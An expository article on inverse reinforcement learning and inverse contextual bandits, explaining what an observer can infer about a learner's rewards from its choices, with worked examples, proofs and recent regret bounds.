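# What an agent's converged behaviour reveals about its rewards

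## The learner, the observer and the missing rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Economists and psychologists study a closely related problem called revealed preference, in which a shopper's purchases are evidence of their tastes. In one version of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has learned to choose well by trial and error, from rewards that nobody else can see. An observer has a record of the situations the agent faced and the choices it made, and has to work out how much they can infer about the rewards from that record.

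Liver transplantation in the United States provides a record of this kind. When a donated liver becomes available, someone must choose a patient from the waiting list. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) uses the national registry's data on patients who registered between 1995 and 2020, and treats each transplant as a situation followed by a choice. The situation is the waiting list when the organ arrived, with eight features for every possible pairing of organ and patient: blood-group mismatch, age, weight difference, dialysis, life support, and three laboratory values (creatinine, bilirubin and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots). The choice is the patient who received the liver. The registry includes survival times, but not how much the decision-makers valued each outcome or which pairings they believed at the time would do well.

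An auditor might want those columns, for instance to find out whether a new guideline changed practice. Hüyük and colleagues fitted a model in which the weight on each feature can drift over the years. INR and creatinine were among the least important features in 2000 but gained a good deal of weight over the following decade. This fits the history. In 2002 the transplant system had adopted MELD, a severity score that relies heavily on those two values, and the data behind the model didn't mention it. The weights fell and rose again with later policy changes, so this record never settled for long. The theory mostly deals with a simpler case, in which the rewards stay fixed and the choices eventually stop changing.

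Rewards can be missing for other reasons too. A film service sees which films a viewer picks but not how much the viewer enjoyed them. The outcome of a medical treatment may come years after the decision. Each of these cases involves a *learner*, which sees its own rewards and improves its choices, and an *observer*, which sees the learner's situations and choices but not its rewards.

### Bandits, gaps and regret

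The simplest model of a learner is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) describes the observer as someone who watches a friend play at a casino. Suppose the friend can choose between two machines. Machine A pays one coin on 60% of plays and machine B pays one coin on 50%, so their mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. The friend does not know these numbers. In each round, the friend plays one machine and sees what it pays, but not what the other would have paid. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the similar example of a doctor, who observes the effects of the treatment prescribed but not those of the treatments withheld.

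A *policy* is a rule that assigns a choice, or a probability for each possible choice, to every situation. In the casino, a policy of trying each machine once and then always playing whichever has the higher average so far can leave the friend on the worse machine forever. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, machine A pays nothing on its first play and machine B pays a coin. A's average is then zero and B's can never fall back to zero, so the friend never returns to A, the better machine. At least one in five players who follow this policy get stuck on B.

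To avoid this, a learner needs *exploration*, which means choosing an option to learn about it, even when another looks better. *Exploitation* means choosing whatever looks best now. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call bandits the most basic sequential problems in which a learner has to balance the two. Mathematicians have worked on bandits since the 1930s.

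The *gap* of an option is the expected reward of the best option minus that of the option in question. Machine B has a gap of 0.1. *Regret* is the total expected reward that a learner has given up by not choosing the best option every time. If n_i(T) is the number of times the learner has chosen option i in the first T rounds, and Δ_i is that option's gap, then

regret after T rounds = Σ_i Δ_i · n_i(T).

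A friend who alternates between the machines plays B 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds and has a regret of 500 coins. The average regret is 0.05 coins per round, and it stays at 0.05 however many rounds the friend plays. A friend who plays B only about √T times in T rounds plays it about 100 times in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of 10 coins and an average of 0.001. After a million rounds, the regret has grown to 100 coins, but the average has dropped to 0.0001.

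The second friend is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that their average regret per round tends to zero. The name is a little misleading, since their total regret may still grow without limit. In this casino, the average regret is 0.1 times B's share of the plays, so that share must also tend to zero. An observer who waits long enough will see a record made up almost entirely of A's.

*Converged behaviour* means the learner's choices once they have stopped changing systematically. These choices need not be good. The unlucky player stuck on machine B has also converged, and the record of that player's late choices looks as steady as that of someone who found the better machine.

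Real decisions rarely repeat exactly. In a *contextual bandit*, the *choice set* varies from round to round. It consists of the options open to the learner in that round and their known features. The learner still sees only the reward of the option it picks. In the standard model, each feature has a fixed weight that the learner does not know, and an option's expected reward is the weighted sum of its features. In an invented transplant problem, urgency has weight 2 and quality of match has weight 1. A patient with urgency 0.5 and match 0.3 has an expected reward of 1.3, and a patient with urgency 0.3 and match 0.8 has an expected reward of 1.4. The second patient is therefore the better choice, and the first has a gap of 0.1. Regret is defined as before, except that the benchmark is now the best option in each round's choice set.

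### Four things an observer may want

"Recovering the rewards" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The least demanding target is the *best action*, which in the casino is the fact that A beats B. Knowing this is enough for anyone who will face the same decision again and can take the same option. A film service that knows a viewer likes thrillers best can put a thriller at the top of the page without knowing how the viewer feels about westerns.

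The next concept is the *decision boundary*, the set of situations at which the best action changes from one option to another. In the invented transplant problem, the two patients tie at 1.4 if the first patient's urgency rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the first patient is the right choice if it rises any further. An observer who knows where all these ties occur can handle waiting lists that the learner never saw, and can tell an auditor how much extra urgency makes up for a poor match.

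*Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) measures success at this by *predictive regret*, which is the expected reward lost per decision by following the observer's inferred rule in new situations of the same kind. If the inferred rule picks the wrong patient on 5% of new lists, and each mistake loses 0.1 of reward on average, the predictive regret is 0.005. The measure rightly penalises a slightly misplaced boundary very little, because the options close to the boundary are nearly equal.

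The third target, the *size of the gaps*, requires more information than the boundary. Multiplying both weights in the transplant example by ten leaves every tie where it was but makes every gap ten times larger. The sizes matter once a choice has a price. If the casino starts charging 0.2 coins for each play of machine A, the friend should switch to B, since A is now worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.5. If B's mean had been 0.1, the friend should have stayed with A. A was the best machine before the charge in both cases, so knowing that is not enough to decide whether to switch.

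Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, describe a laboratory use. Engineers already use bandit algorithms to search for good ways of charging batteries. An observer who could estimate the value of each charging protocol from the record of what the algorithm tried would not have to pay to run the experiment again. Guo and colleagues distinguish estimating these values from the easier task of ranking the options, for which they propose counting how often the learner chose each one.

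The hardest thing to infer is a *reward function usable in a different problem*. Someone who has watched a commuter take the train every morning can predict tomorrow's journey. If the city opens a tram line, the observer also needs to know whether the commuter cares about speed, price or a quiet seat, and cannot tell this from the habit alone. Guo and colleagues point out that the best policy can vary a great deal between environments, so a copied policy may be useless in a new one where a learned reward function would still apply. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) addresses this need with a problem in which an agent acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks and tries to limit the number in which its behaviour surprises that person.

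Correct gaps in the old problem may not be enough for this. Suppose that on every waiting list in the record, patients' ages rose in strict proportion to their urgency. An observer could then get every gap right while attributing the effect of urgency to age. The error would do no harm until a new list included younger patients who were more urgent than the older ones.

### Russell's question

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the general problem to AI researchers in a short 1998 paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, partly because nobody can look up the reward function of a person or an animal. He proposed measuring an agent's behaviour over time and computing from it the reward function that the agent is optimising. Guo and colleagues quote him as also asking whether this could be done "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

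*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the first formal treatment, assumes that the agent has finished learning and behaves optimally. It describes the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set is always large, and it includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when unlimited observations of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Rewards are not identifiable from optimal behaviour. Even so, researchers continued to assume that the agent had finished learning. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) still describes the assumption that the agent follows one unchanging policy as typical.

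Work on bandits returned to the "during" half of the question. Guo and colleagues reason that we can learn something about how bad an option is from when a learner gives up on it, and that a record of only best choices lacks this information. Petriconi and colleagues agree that the exploring phase is the informative one, but they try to recover what the learner believed the gaps to be, because a learner acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. If the friend in the casino has had a run of bad luck on machine B, their choices will reflect that luck as well as the true 0.5.

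### Redundant rewards, or only the best action?

Two papers from the spring of 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about what a learner's behaviour reveals about its rewards once it has finished, or nearly finished, learning. In March, Kong and colleagues concluded that "the reward signal becomes redundant in the limit", because the learner's settled choices already show where the best action changes. In May, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, proved in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that an observer of a no-regret learner can in general recover its preferred action but nothing more about its preferences.

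These two results are compatible because they concern different targets. The theorem of Kong and colleagues bounds predictive regret, and so concerns the decision boundary. It also assumes a contextual bandit, in which the learner keeps meeting new choice sets and each choice rules out some of the weights the observer might have considered. The impossibility result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns the reward values themselves, and their counterexample is a learner that faces one fixed set of actions and plays the same action every time. They order their measures of error from weak (matching the best action) to strong (matching the full rewards). At the weak end, they prove a guarantee for every no-regret learner.

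Some of the apparent conflict comes from wording. Kong and colleagues end their paper by calling the learner's utility function "entirely recoverable" from the record, but their theorem proves less than that. Earlier in the paper, they concede that many different sets of weights can explain the learner's choices equally well, and they give this as their reason for measuring predictive regret.

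## One repeated decision: the best action is recoverable, the rest is not

Suppose the learner chooses among the same three actions in every round, and each action has a fixed reward between 0 and 1. Before each round, the observer looks at the actions taken so far and guesses all three rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how accurate these guesses can be if the observer knows nothing about the learner except that its regret after T rounds is at most f(T), where f(T)/T tends to zero.

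### Two sets of rewards, one record

A learner that plays action 1 in every round produces the same record whether the rewards are (1, 0, 0) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its regret is zero in both cases, because action 1 is the best action under the first rewards and ties with the others under the second.

The observer's guesses depend only on the record, so they are also the same in both cases. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of rewards is

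√((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.816.

By the triangle inequality, the distances from any guess to the two sets of rewards add up to at least 0.816. Over T rounds, the observer's total errors in the two cases therefore add up to at least 0.816T, so the larger of the two is at least 0.408T. Guessing the midpoint, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), gives an error of 0.408 per round in both cases, so no other strategy has a better worst case. Waiting doesn't help, because seeing the agent choose action 1 again gives the observer no new information. With more actions, the same argument gives a slightly larger error per round, approaching 0.5.

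Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the ambiguity back to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on control theory. Like Ng and Russell, they consider an agent that already acts optimally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the ambiguity can remain even when the observer has watched the agent from its first round.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues require low regret only under the true rewards, so a learner that always plays action 1 qualifies even if it chose that action by luck. The obvious objection is that this learner would do terribly if the rewards were (0, 1, 0), whereas people usually expect a no-regret learner to do well whatever the rewards are.

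The result doesn't depend on luck. A learner can try each action once and then stick with whichever gave the highest reward, choosing the lowest-numbered action if there is a tie. Its regret never exceeds 2, whatever the rewards. Under both (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), it plays 1, 2, 3 and then 1 forever, so the observer still can't tell the two sets of rewards apart.

A learner must explore more when rewards are noisy, a case Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave for future work. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, proved that if a learner's regret grows no faster than T^(1−δ), for some fixed δ > 0, in every problem of this kind, it must try every option at least on the order of log T times on average. Those extra tries need not reveal much about the gaps, because a learner can schedule them in advance so that their number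 and timing don't depend on the rewards.

### Copying the learner

An observer that only needs to choose well has a simple strategy. It picks any action b in the first round, then copies the learner's action from the previous round in every later round. To fit this strategy into a problem about guessing rewards, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer guess a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for all the others.

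The proof that this works takes one line. Write gap(a) for the gap of action a, and a₁, a₂, … for the learner's actions. The observer's total loss over T rounds is

gap(b) + gap(a₁) + gap(a₂) + … + gap(a_{T−1}) ≤ 1 + f(T).

The first term is at most 1 because the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The other terms are the learner's losses, delayed by one round, and they add up to no more than its regret. In the casino example, the friend's regret was 10 coins after 10,000 rounds, so someone copying the friend loses at most 10.1 coins. The copier doesn't need to know how the friend chooses, how fast the friend learns, or when the friend has settled on a choice.

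Copying the learner repeats every exploratory mistake. An observer can often avoid this by choosing the option that the learner has played most often so far. Jung and colleagues call such an observer a free rider, and show that its total regret can stay below a fixed number however many rounds are played, even though the regret of a learner working alone must grow like log T over T rounds. The free rider can choose wrongly only in a round where the learner has spent at least half of its earlier rounds on inferior options. If the probability of this falls fast enough over time, the expected number of such rounds is finite. The probability falls fast enough for the standard algorithm UCB (upper confidence bound), which plays the option with the highest optimistic estimate and becomes less optimistic about an option the more it tries it.

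Low regret on average isn't quite enough for this stronger result. Jung and colleagues describe a learner that divides time into stretches, each three times as long as the last. At the start of stretch j it gives up with probability 1/3^j, and then plays the worst-looking option until the stretch ends. Giving up costs an amount proportional to 3^j, so each stretch adds roughly a constant to the learner's expected regret, and the total grows like log T. The free rider follows the learner into these bad stretches and also loses a roughly constant amount in each, on average. (Jung and colleagues give the free rider's loss as proportional to T, but their sum leaves out the probability that the learner gives up. With it included, they have shown growth like log T, which still rules out a fixed limit.)

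An observer who must give a single answer at the end can name the most-played action. With K actions, the learner has played it at least T/K times, so its gap is at most K·f(T)/T. For a learner with three actions and a regret of at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, the most-played action is within 0.03 of the best. It may not be the best if the top two actions differ by less than that.

Petriconi and colleagues are more cautious. They also use the most-played option, but only as a reference point, because an observer who never sees rewards cannot identify the best one. Both positions are right, because the guarantee depends on assuming that the learner's regret is low, and the observer cannot check that from the record, as the unlucky player stuck on machine B showed.

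### Measuring the error

If all three rewards are 1/3, a copier's guess of (1, 0, 0) does no harm when used to choose an action, because all three actions are equally good, but it is a poor estimate of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use several measures of error, each summed over the rounds.

The *best-response* error is the reward lost by taking whichever action the guess ranks highest. Here it is zero because all actions are equally good.

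Another measure compares *Boltzmann policies*, which choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance, and a larger β favours the better actions more strongly. With β = 1, rewards of (1, 0, 0) give probabilities of about 58%, 21% and 21%, while equal rewards give about 33% each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues convert the guessed and true rewards into Boltzmann policies and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. To score well, the observer needs roughly the right reward gaps for every action that the guess makes likely.

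The strictest measures compare the rewards directly, using either the Euclidean distance or the *largest error* in any single reward.

In the example with two sets of rewards, the observer fails on all of these except the best-response error. The rewards for action 1 differ by 2/3, so the largest error must average at least 1/3 per round in one of the two cases. For the Boltzmann policies, the divergence is at least half the square of the total difference in probabilities, by Pinsker's inequality. With β = 1, the divergence therefore averages at least 0.029 per round in one of the cases. This bound doesn't shrink as T increases, so the total divergence grows in proportion to T.

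For no-regret learners, the results are as follows.

| Measure of error | One repeated decision | Several states |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Proved: total at most 1 + f(T) | Stated, with a one-sentence argument: total at most the number of states + f(T) |
| Divergence between Boltzmann policies | Proved: total can grow in proportion to T | Same, since one state is a special case |
| Largest reward error | Proved: total can grow in proportion to T | Same, since one state is a special case |

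The paper labels none of these as conjectures. Its conjectures all concern learners whose choices settle into a Boltzmann policy, so the observer keeps learning something about every action.

### Does copying work with several states?

The top right entry in the table needs more care than the others. In a problem with several states, the learner's action can affect which state comes next. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that the observer copy the learner's most recent action in each state. They say the earlier proof then applies, with one blind guess for each state instead of a single blind guess.

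This is correct if the actions do not affect the next state. The learner and the observer then pass through the same sequence of states. On its first visit to each state, the observer guesses blindly and loses at most 1. On later visits, it repeats a choice whose loss is already part of the learner's regret.

When actions affect the next state, the result is false as stated. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses an example called "Heaven or Hell". The first action leads permanently either to Heaven, where the reward is 1 in every later round, or to Hell, where it is 0. If the learner happens to choose Heaven, its regret is zero, and since there are three states, the observer should lose at most 3. But the observer has to make its first choice before it has seen the learner act. If it chooses Hell, it loses T − 1 over T rounds,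 which is 9,999 when T is 10,000. No strategy can guarantee a smaller loss, because the observer has no evidence about which action leads to Heaven.

For several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the best-response error as the difference between the reward from the best policy and the reward from the observer's policy, with each policy following its own path from the start. The proof for one repeated decision does not extend to this definition, because it matches the observer's losses to the learner's round by round, and that no longer works once the two are in different states.

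Plaut and colleagues separate the two sources of loss in their work on learning from a mentor. Part of the agent's regret comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and the rest comes from reaching worse states. All actions in Hell are equally useless, so the observer's whole loss comes from reaching a worse state, and the copying argument does not limit that loss.

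Plaut and colleagues point out that no learner can guarantee low regret in Heaven or Hell, and that such guarantees need some extra assumption, for example that the learner can recover from any error. That assumption is not enough for an observer who copies the learner. Suppose there are two rooms with an open door between them. Staying in room 1 gives a reward of 1 per round, and everything else gives 0. The learner starts in room 1 and stays there. The observer's blind first guess takes it into room 2, where the learner has never been, so the observer has nothing to copy there. If its default is to stay put, it will get no reward for the rest of the game, even though room 1 is one step away. It could escape by trying actions at random, but then it would be exploring, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

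A learner that had checked room 2 itself would have shown the observer the way out. So some version of the claim may hold for thorough learners in forgiving environments, but the proof would have to follow the path the observer takes.

Imitation learning, where a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, has the same difficulty. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) review the standard analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a reward of up to 1, and an imitator disagrees with the expert in 1% of the states that the expert visits. It makes about one mistake per attempt. If the expert could recover from any single mistake while losing only 1, the imitator might lose only about 1. In general, the bound on the loss is the disagreement rate times the square of the number of steps, which here is 100, the entire reward. Earlier work had shown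 that losses can grow with the square of the number of steps even in a task with only three states. The usual remedy is to let the imitator ask the expert what to do in the states the imitator reaches, but an observer that can only watch cannot ask.

### When the best option is gone

For one repeated decision, copying the learner is a good substitute for knowing the rewards as long as the observer has the same options and wants the same things, but either condition may not hold.

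Suppose machine 1 breaks down and the observer has to choose between machines 2 and 3. The learner that tried each machine once and then stuck with the first would have left the same record whether the rewards were (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0, 0.9). Tossing a coin loses an average of 0.45 per round compared with knowing the rewards, and no use of the record can guarantee a smaller average loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the best action "might not be very useful in practice".

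The observer may also have different tastes. Jung and colleagues imagine diners who weigh a restaurant's features differently, such as its noise level or its vegetarian menu. A newcomer might know the other diners' weights, how they decide, and every restaurant they have visited, but not how much they enjoyed the meals. Jung and colleagues prove that the newcomer's regret can still grow like log T, the same rate as for a good learner exploring alone, even if the other diners try every restaurant often and choose well for themselves.

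## Many different decisions: how choices trace out a decision boundary

The observer who had to choose between machines 2 and 3 could not tell which was better, because machine 1 had always been available to the learner. If machine 1 had broken down for one round while the learner was still playing, the learner would have picked the better of the other two, and the observer could have copied that choice. When the available options change from round to round, each round gives the observer a new comparison. If the options share features, as patients on a waiting list do, these comparisons also provide evidence about options the learner has never faced.

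We can use the weighted-sum model from the transplant example, with d features and fixed weights, to see how much evidence the choices provide. We assume that the learner already knows the weights and always picks the best option. The observer knows the features but not the weights.

### Each choice cuts the possible weights

Write w for the list of weights, x_a for the features of option a, and w · x_a for the weighted sum. If the learner picks a when b was also available, then w · x_a is at least as large as w · x_b, which is the same as

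w · (x_a − x_b) ≥ 0.

The weights that satisfy this condition fill a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. On the boundary, a and b tie. Picking one option out of ten gives nine such conditions, one for each rejected option.

In the invented transplant problem, the learner preferred a patient with urgency 0.3 and match 0.8 to one with urgency 0.5 and match 0.3. The preferred patient was 0.2 lower on urgency and 0.5 higher on match, so 0.5 times the weight on match must be at least 0.2 times the weight on urgency. An observer who assumes that both weights are positive can conclude that urgency counts at most 2.5 times as much as match. Urgency actually counts twice as much, so if the other patient's urgency had been 0.6, the learner would have chosen that patient, and the observer could have concluded that urgency counts at least 1.67 times as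 much as match.

With two features, the observer can describe the direction of the weights by an angle. Suppose the true direction is 30 degrees. If the learner makes a choice whose difference vector points at −50 degrees, the weights must point within 90 degrees of that vector, which leaves the directions from −140 to 40 degrees. A second choice, with a difference vector at 115 degrees, leaves the directions from 25 to 205 degrees. Together, the two choices leave only the directions from 25 to 40 degrees.

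Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, bound how much such an observer can still lose. If the weights have length 1 and the options in a choice set are at most 1 apart, an observer whose estimate is off by an angle θ of at most 90 degrees loses at most sin θ on any decision. The worst case is when two options tie under the estimate and the observer picks the worse one. An observer who guesses the middle of the remaining range, 32.5 degrees, is off by at most 7.5 degrees and loses at most 0.13 per decision.

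An observer can't learn the length of the arrow from any number of choices, because doubling every weight leaves them all the same. But an observer who knew the arrow's exact direction would know every gap up to one common factor, and could work out, for example, that one patient's advantage over another is three times as large as some other advantage. If one feature is a price, the observer can also express all the other weights in coins, and the common factor no longer matters.

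The decision boundary is enough to copy an agent's decisions. When an agent already follows a fixed optimal policy, Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, treats the boundary as the target for reconstruction rather than the values behind it.

### Large gaps and near-ties

Now suppose the learner never faces a close decision. Let the weights and all the difference vectors have length 1, so each gap is the cosine of the angle between a difference vector and the weights. If every gap is at least 0.2, every difference vector lies within 78.5 degrees of the true weights. The weights could then turn by 11.5 degrees in any direction without changing a single choice. In the plane example, every direction from 18.5 to 41.5 degrees would produce the same record.

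This makes the learner easy to copy, because the observer's estimate only has to come within 11.5 degrees of the truth. The observer can learn to copy the learner with few mistakes by using an old learning rule called the perceptron. It starts with all weights at zero and always recommends the best option under its current estimate. Whenever the learner picks something else, the observer subtracts the recommended option's vector from that of the learner's option and adds the result to its estimate.

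Each correction raises the product of the estimate with the true weights by at least 0.2. It raises the squared length of the estimate by at most 1, because under the old estimate the learner's option was no better than the recommended one. After M mistakes, the product is at least 0.2M and the length is at most √M. The product cannot exceed the length, so 0.2M ≤ √M, and the observer makes at most 25 mistakes, regardless of the number of features.

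A million more decisions of the same kind would not narrow the 23-degree range for the direction of the weights. To place that direction between 29 and 31 degrees, the observer would need to see choices with difference vectors at −59 and 119 degrees, where the gap between the options is only 0.017. Near-ties like these locate the boundary. A commuter who has only chosen between a fast, cheap train and a slow, expensive bus has revealed nothing about how much they would pay to save ten minutes.

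At the other extreme, a single choice can reveal the whole direction. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) points out that this happens when the choice set has a curved edge. If the learner can pick any point on a disc, it picks the point at exactly 30 degrees. The points on either side are almost as good, so this one choice shows what the learner prefers among countless nearly equal options.

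If the gap is guaranteed to be at least Δ, the perceptron argument limits the observer to at most 1/Δ² mistakes. Oki and Sakaue report a regret bound of the same form from earlier work, but they warn that some decisions in a long record may be very close to ties. The bound grows without limit as Δ approaches zero, so a guarantee for all records needs another argument.

### How fast an observer can learn from choices

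Researchers call this problem *online inverse linear optimisation*. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) give the example of a navigation service that recommends a route and then observes which route the driver takes. Routes differ in travel time, traffic, distance and number of turns, and the service isn't told how the driver weighs these against each other.

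In each round, a choice set appears, the observer recommends an option, and then the observer sees the learner's own choice. (These papers call the recommending party the "learner" and the party it watches the "agent" or "expert".) Write x_t for the learner's choice in round t and x̂_t for the recommendation. The observer's regret is the total reward lost by following the recommendations:

R_T = Σ_t w · (x_t − x̂_t).

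The observer never sees the terms of this sum. In the usual version, the weights and the options have length at most 1, so a single bad recommendation adds at most 2 to the sum. Unlike predictive regret, this measure doesn't require new situations to resemble old ones. An adversary who knows everything the observer has done so far may pick each choice set.

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the problem in 2017 and showed that the observer's regret need not grow faster than √T. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, summarise the argument. The observer uses online gradient descent, which here amounts to making the perceptron's corrections in small steps. If ŵ_t is the observer's estimate in round t, the standard guarantee for this method is that, for some constant C,

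Σ_t (ŵ_t − w) · (x̂_t − x_t) ≤ C√T.

The left side is the sum of ŵ_t · (x̂_t − x_t) plus the sum of w · (x_t − x̂_t). The first sum cannot be negative, because x̂_t is the best option under ŵ_t. The second sum is the observer's regret, so the regret is also at most C√T.

Gollapudi and colleagues get much slower growth by tracking all the weights that fit the record so far. The observer uses this set's centre of gravity as its estimate. If the recommendation differs from the learner's choice, the estimate lies outside the new half-space or on its boundary. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set removes at least 1/e of its volume, or about 37%.

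Volume alone is not enough, however. A long, thin sliver has almost no volume but still leaves the observer very unsure of the weights along its length. Gollapudi and colleagues therefore thicken the set by 1/T on all sides and use the centre of the thickened set. They then divide the rounds according to how wide the remaining set is in the direction of the new cut:

- If the width is less than 50d/T, the mistake is cheap. All such rounds together cost at most a constant times d.
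- If the width is greater, the cut removes at least 10% of the thickened volume. That volume starts at no more than 2^d times the volume of a unit ball. It can never fall below 1/T^d times that volume, because a ball of radius 1/T always fits inside. Cuts of this kind can therefore happen at most about 9.5 · d · ln(2T) times, and each costs at most 2.

The observer's regret is thus of order d log T. When T rises from ten thousand to a million rounds, √T grows tenfold, while ln(2T) grows by less than half.

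This method slows down as the record gets longer, because the observer has to store all the past cuts. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that it needs d⁵T³ or more computation per round. They use the online Newton step instead, which achieves the same order of regret with computation per round that does not depend on T. It keeps one estimate and a d × d matrix that records the directions of past corrections. It takes small steps in directions it has often corrected before and larger steps in new ones.

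The improvement from √T to log T depends on the learner's choices being optimal. Write r_t for (ŵ_t − w) · (x̂_t − x_t), the term in the sum above. Up to constants, the Newton method guarantees that

Σ r_t ≤ (d log T)/η + η Σ r_t²,

where η is a setting that the observer chooses. In most online problems, r_t can be negative, so positive and negative terms can cancel on the left while their squares add up on the right. Here r_t is never negative, because the observer and the learner each pick the best option by their own weights. If r_t is at most B, then r_t² is at most B · r_t. Setting η to 1/(5B) makes the last term at most a fifth of the left side. Moving it across leaves a bound of order B · d log T.

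### Are choices better evidence than rewards?

Sakaue and colleagues compare this with a bandit problem with the same linear rewards, where the learner sees only noisy rewards for its own choices. That learner's regret is at least of order d√T in the worst case. Observing good choices, even without seeing any rewards, can therefore lead to far lower regret than learning from one's own noisy rewards.

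This doesn't mean that choices contain more information than rewards in general. The choices here are noiseless, unlike the rewards in the bandit problem. To find out which of two similar options is better, a learner has to average many noisy rewards. Once it has done so, an observer can tell which option is better from a single choice.

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by studying the geometric game that underlies these methods. In each round, an observer guesses the weights and receives a direction in which the true weights lie at least as far out as the guess. The loss is the distance between the guess and the true weights along that direction. If the observer also learns the exact loss after each round, the smallest total loss it can guarantee is √d times the greatest length the weights can have. *Optimal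 and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that guarantees less than 6.4 times that amount without seeing any losses. So when the aim is to make good decisions, learning the exact losses improves the best possible guarantee by at most a constant factor.

### Regret that stops growing

A bound of order d log T still allows the total loss to grow without limit. Several papers from 2026 give bounds that don't depend on T.

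The easiest case is a learner that picks a fixed number of items from a changing list, such as five songs from those available that day. Each song has its own weight, and if the learner takes song A and leaves song B, then A has the higher weight. A catalogue of 20 songs contains 190 pairs. Oki and Sakaue show that every wrong recommendation reveals the order of at least one new pair, so the observer makes at most 190 mistakes. They also use a volume argument to reduce the regret for d songs from order d² to order d log d. But the learner's choices depend only on the order of the weights, so they never reveal how much more it likes one song than another.

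*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) also proves that the observer makes only finitely many mistakes when the options consist of whole-number quantities within fixed limits.

For arbitrary choice sets, Gollapudi and colleagues proved a regret bound in 2021 that does not depend on T, but it grew faster than exponentially with the number of features, d. Dewasurendra reduced the bound to order d in 2026 with a method that takes far too long to run when d is large. Cai and colleagues then found a fast method with the same order of regret. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro produced their main result from a single prompt.

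Cai and colleagues say the logarithm disappears because they change how the matrix grows. In the plain version of the method, the squared length of the steps shrinks like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like log T. With their change, the squared length shrinks like 1/t², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the order to √d, using a randomised method with no practical limit on its running time. Gupta and colleagues achieved the same order with an efficient, deterministic method. Earlier methods keep a permanent record of each direction they have explored, so they must add records cautiously. Gupta and colleagues' method cancels a record once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the record was made. Their bound on the observer's regret is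 13√d, so with 100 features the observer loses less than 130 in total, however long it watches.

| Method | Order of the observer's regret | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | √T | Proportional to d, plus a projection |
| Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ log T | Grows with T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T | Grows with T |
| Sakaue and colleagues | d log T | Proportional to d², plus a projection |
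| Cai and colleagues | d | Proportional to d² |
| Sakaue | √d | Finite, but no practical limit |
| Gupta and colleagues | √d | Grows with T, but stays manageable |

The √d bound is consistent with the result of Sakaue and colleagues, who proved in 2025 that no observer can guarantee a regret below order d, because the two bounds differ only in their units. Both results can use the same example, in which round i offers two options that differ only in feature i. The weight on that feature is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and nothing in the earlier rounds reveals which, so any observer picks the wrong option half the time.

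If the two options have values of 1 and −1 on the feature, a mistake gives a loss of 2/√d. The average loss is 1/√d per round, which adds up to √d over d rounds. In the 2025 version, the options get longer as d increases, so the loss from a mistake stays the same and the total loss is proportional to d. If the options have length at most 1, both the lower bound and the best upper bound are of order √d.

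An observer can have a finite total loss and still make mistakes forever, for example by losing 1, then 1/4, then 1/9 and so on. The total loss can also be finite without the observer finding the weights. In the example with guaranteed gaps, the mistakes stop, but the direction remains uncertain by 23 degrees.

### A greedy observer can fail

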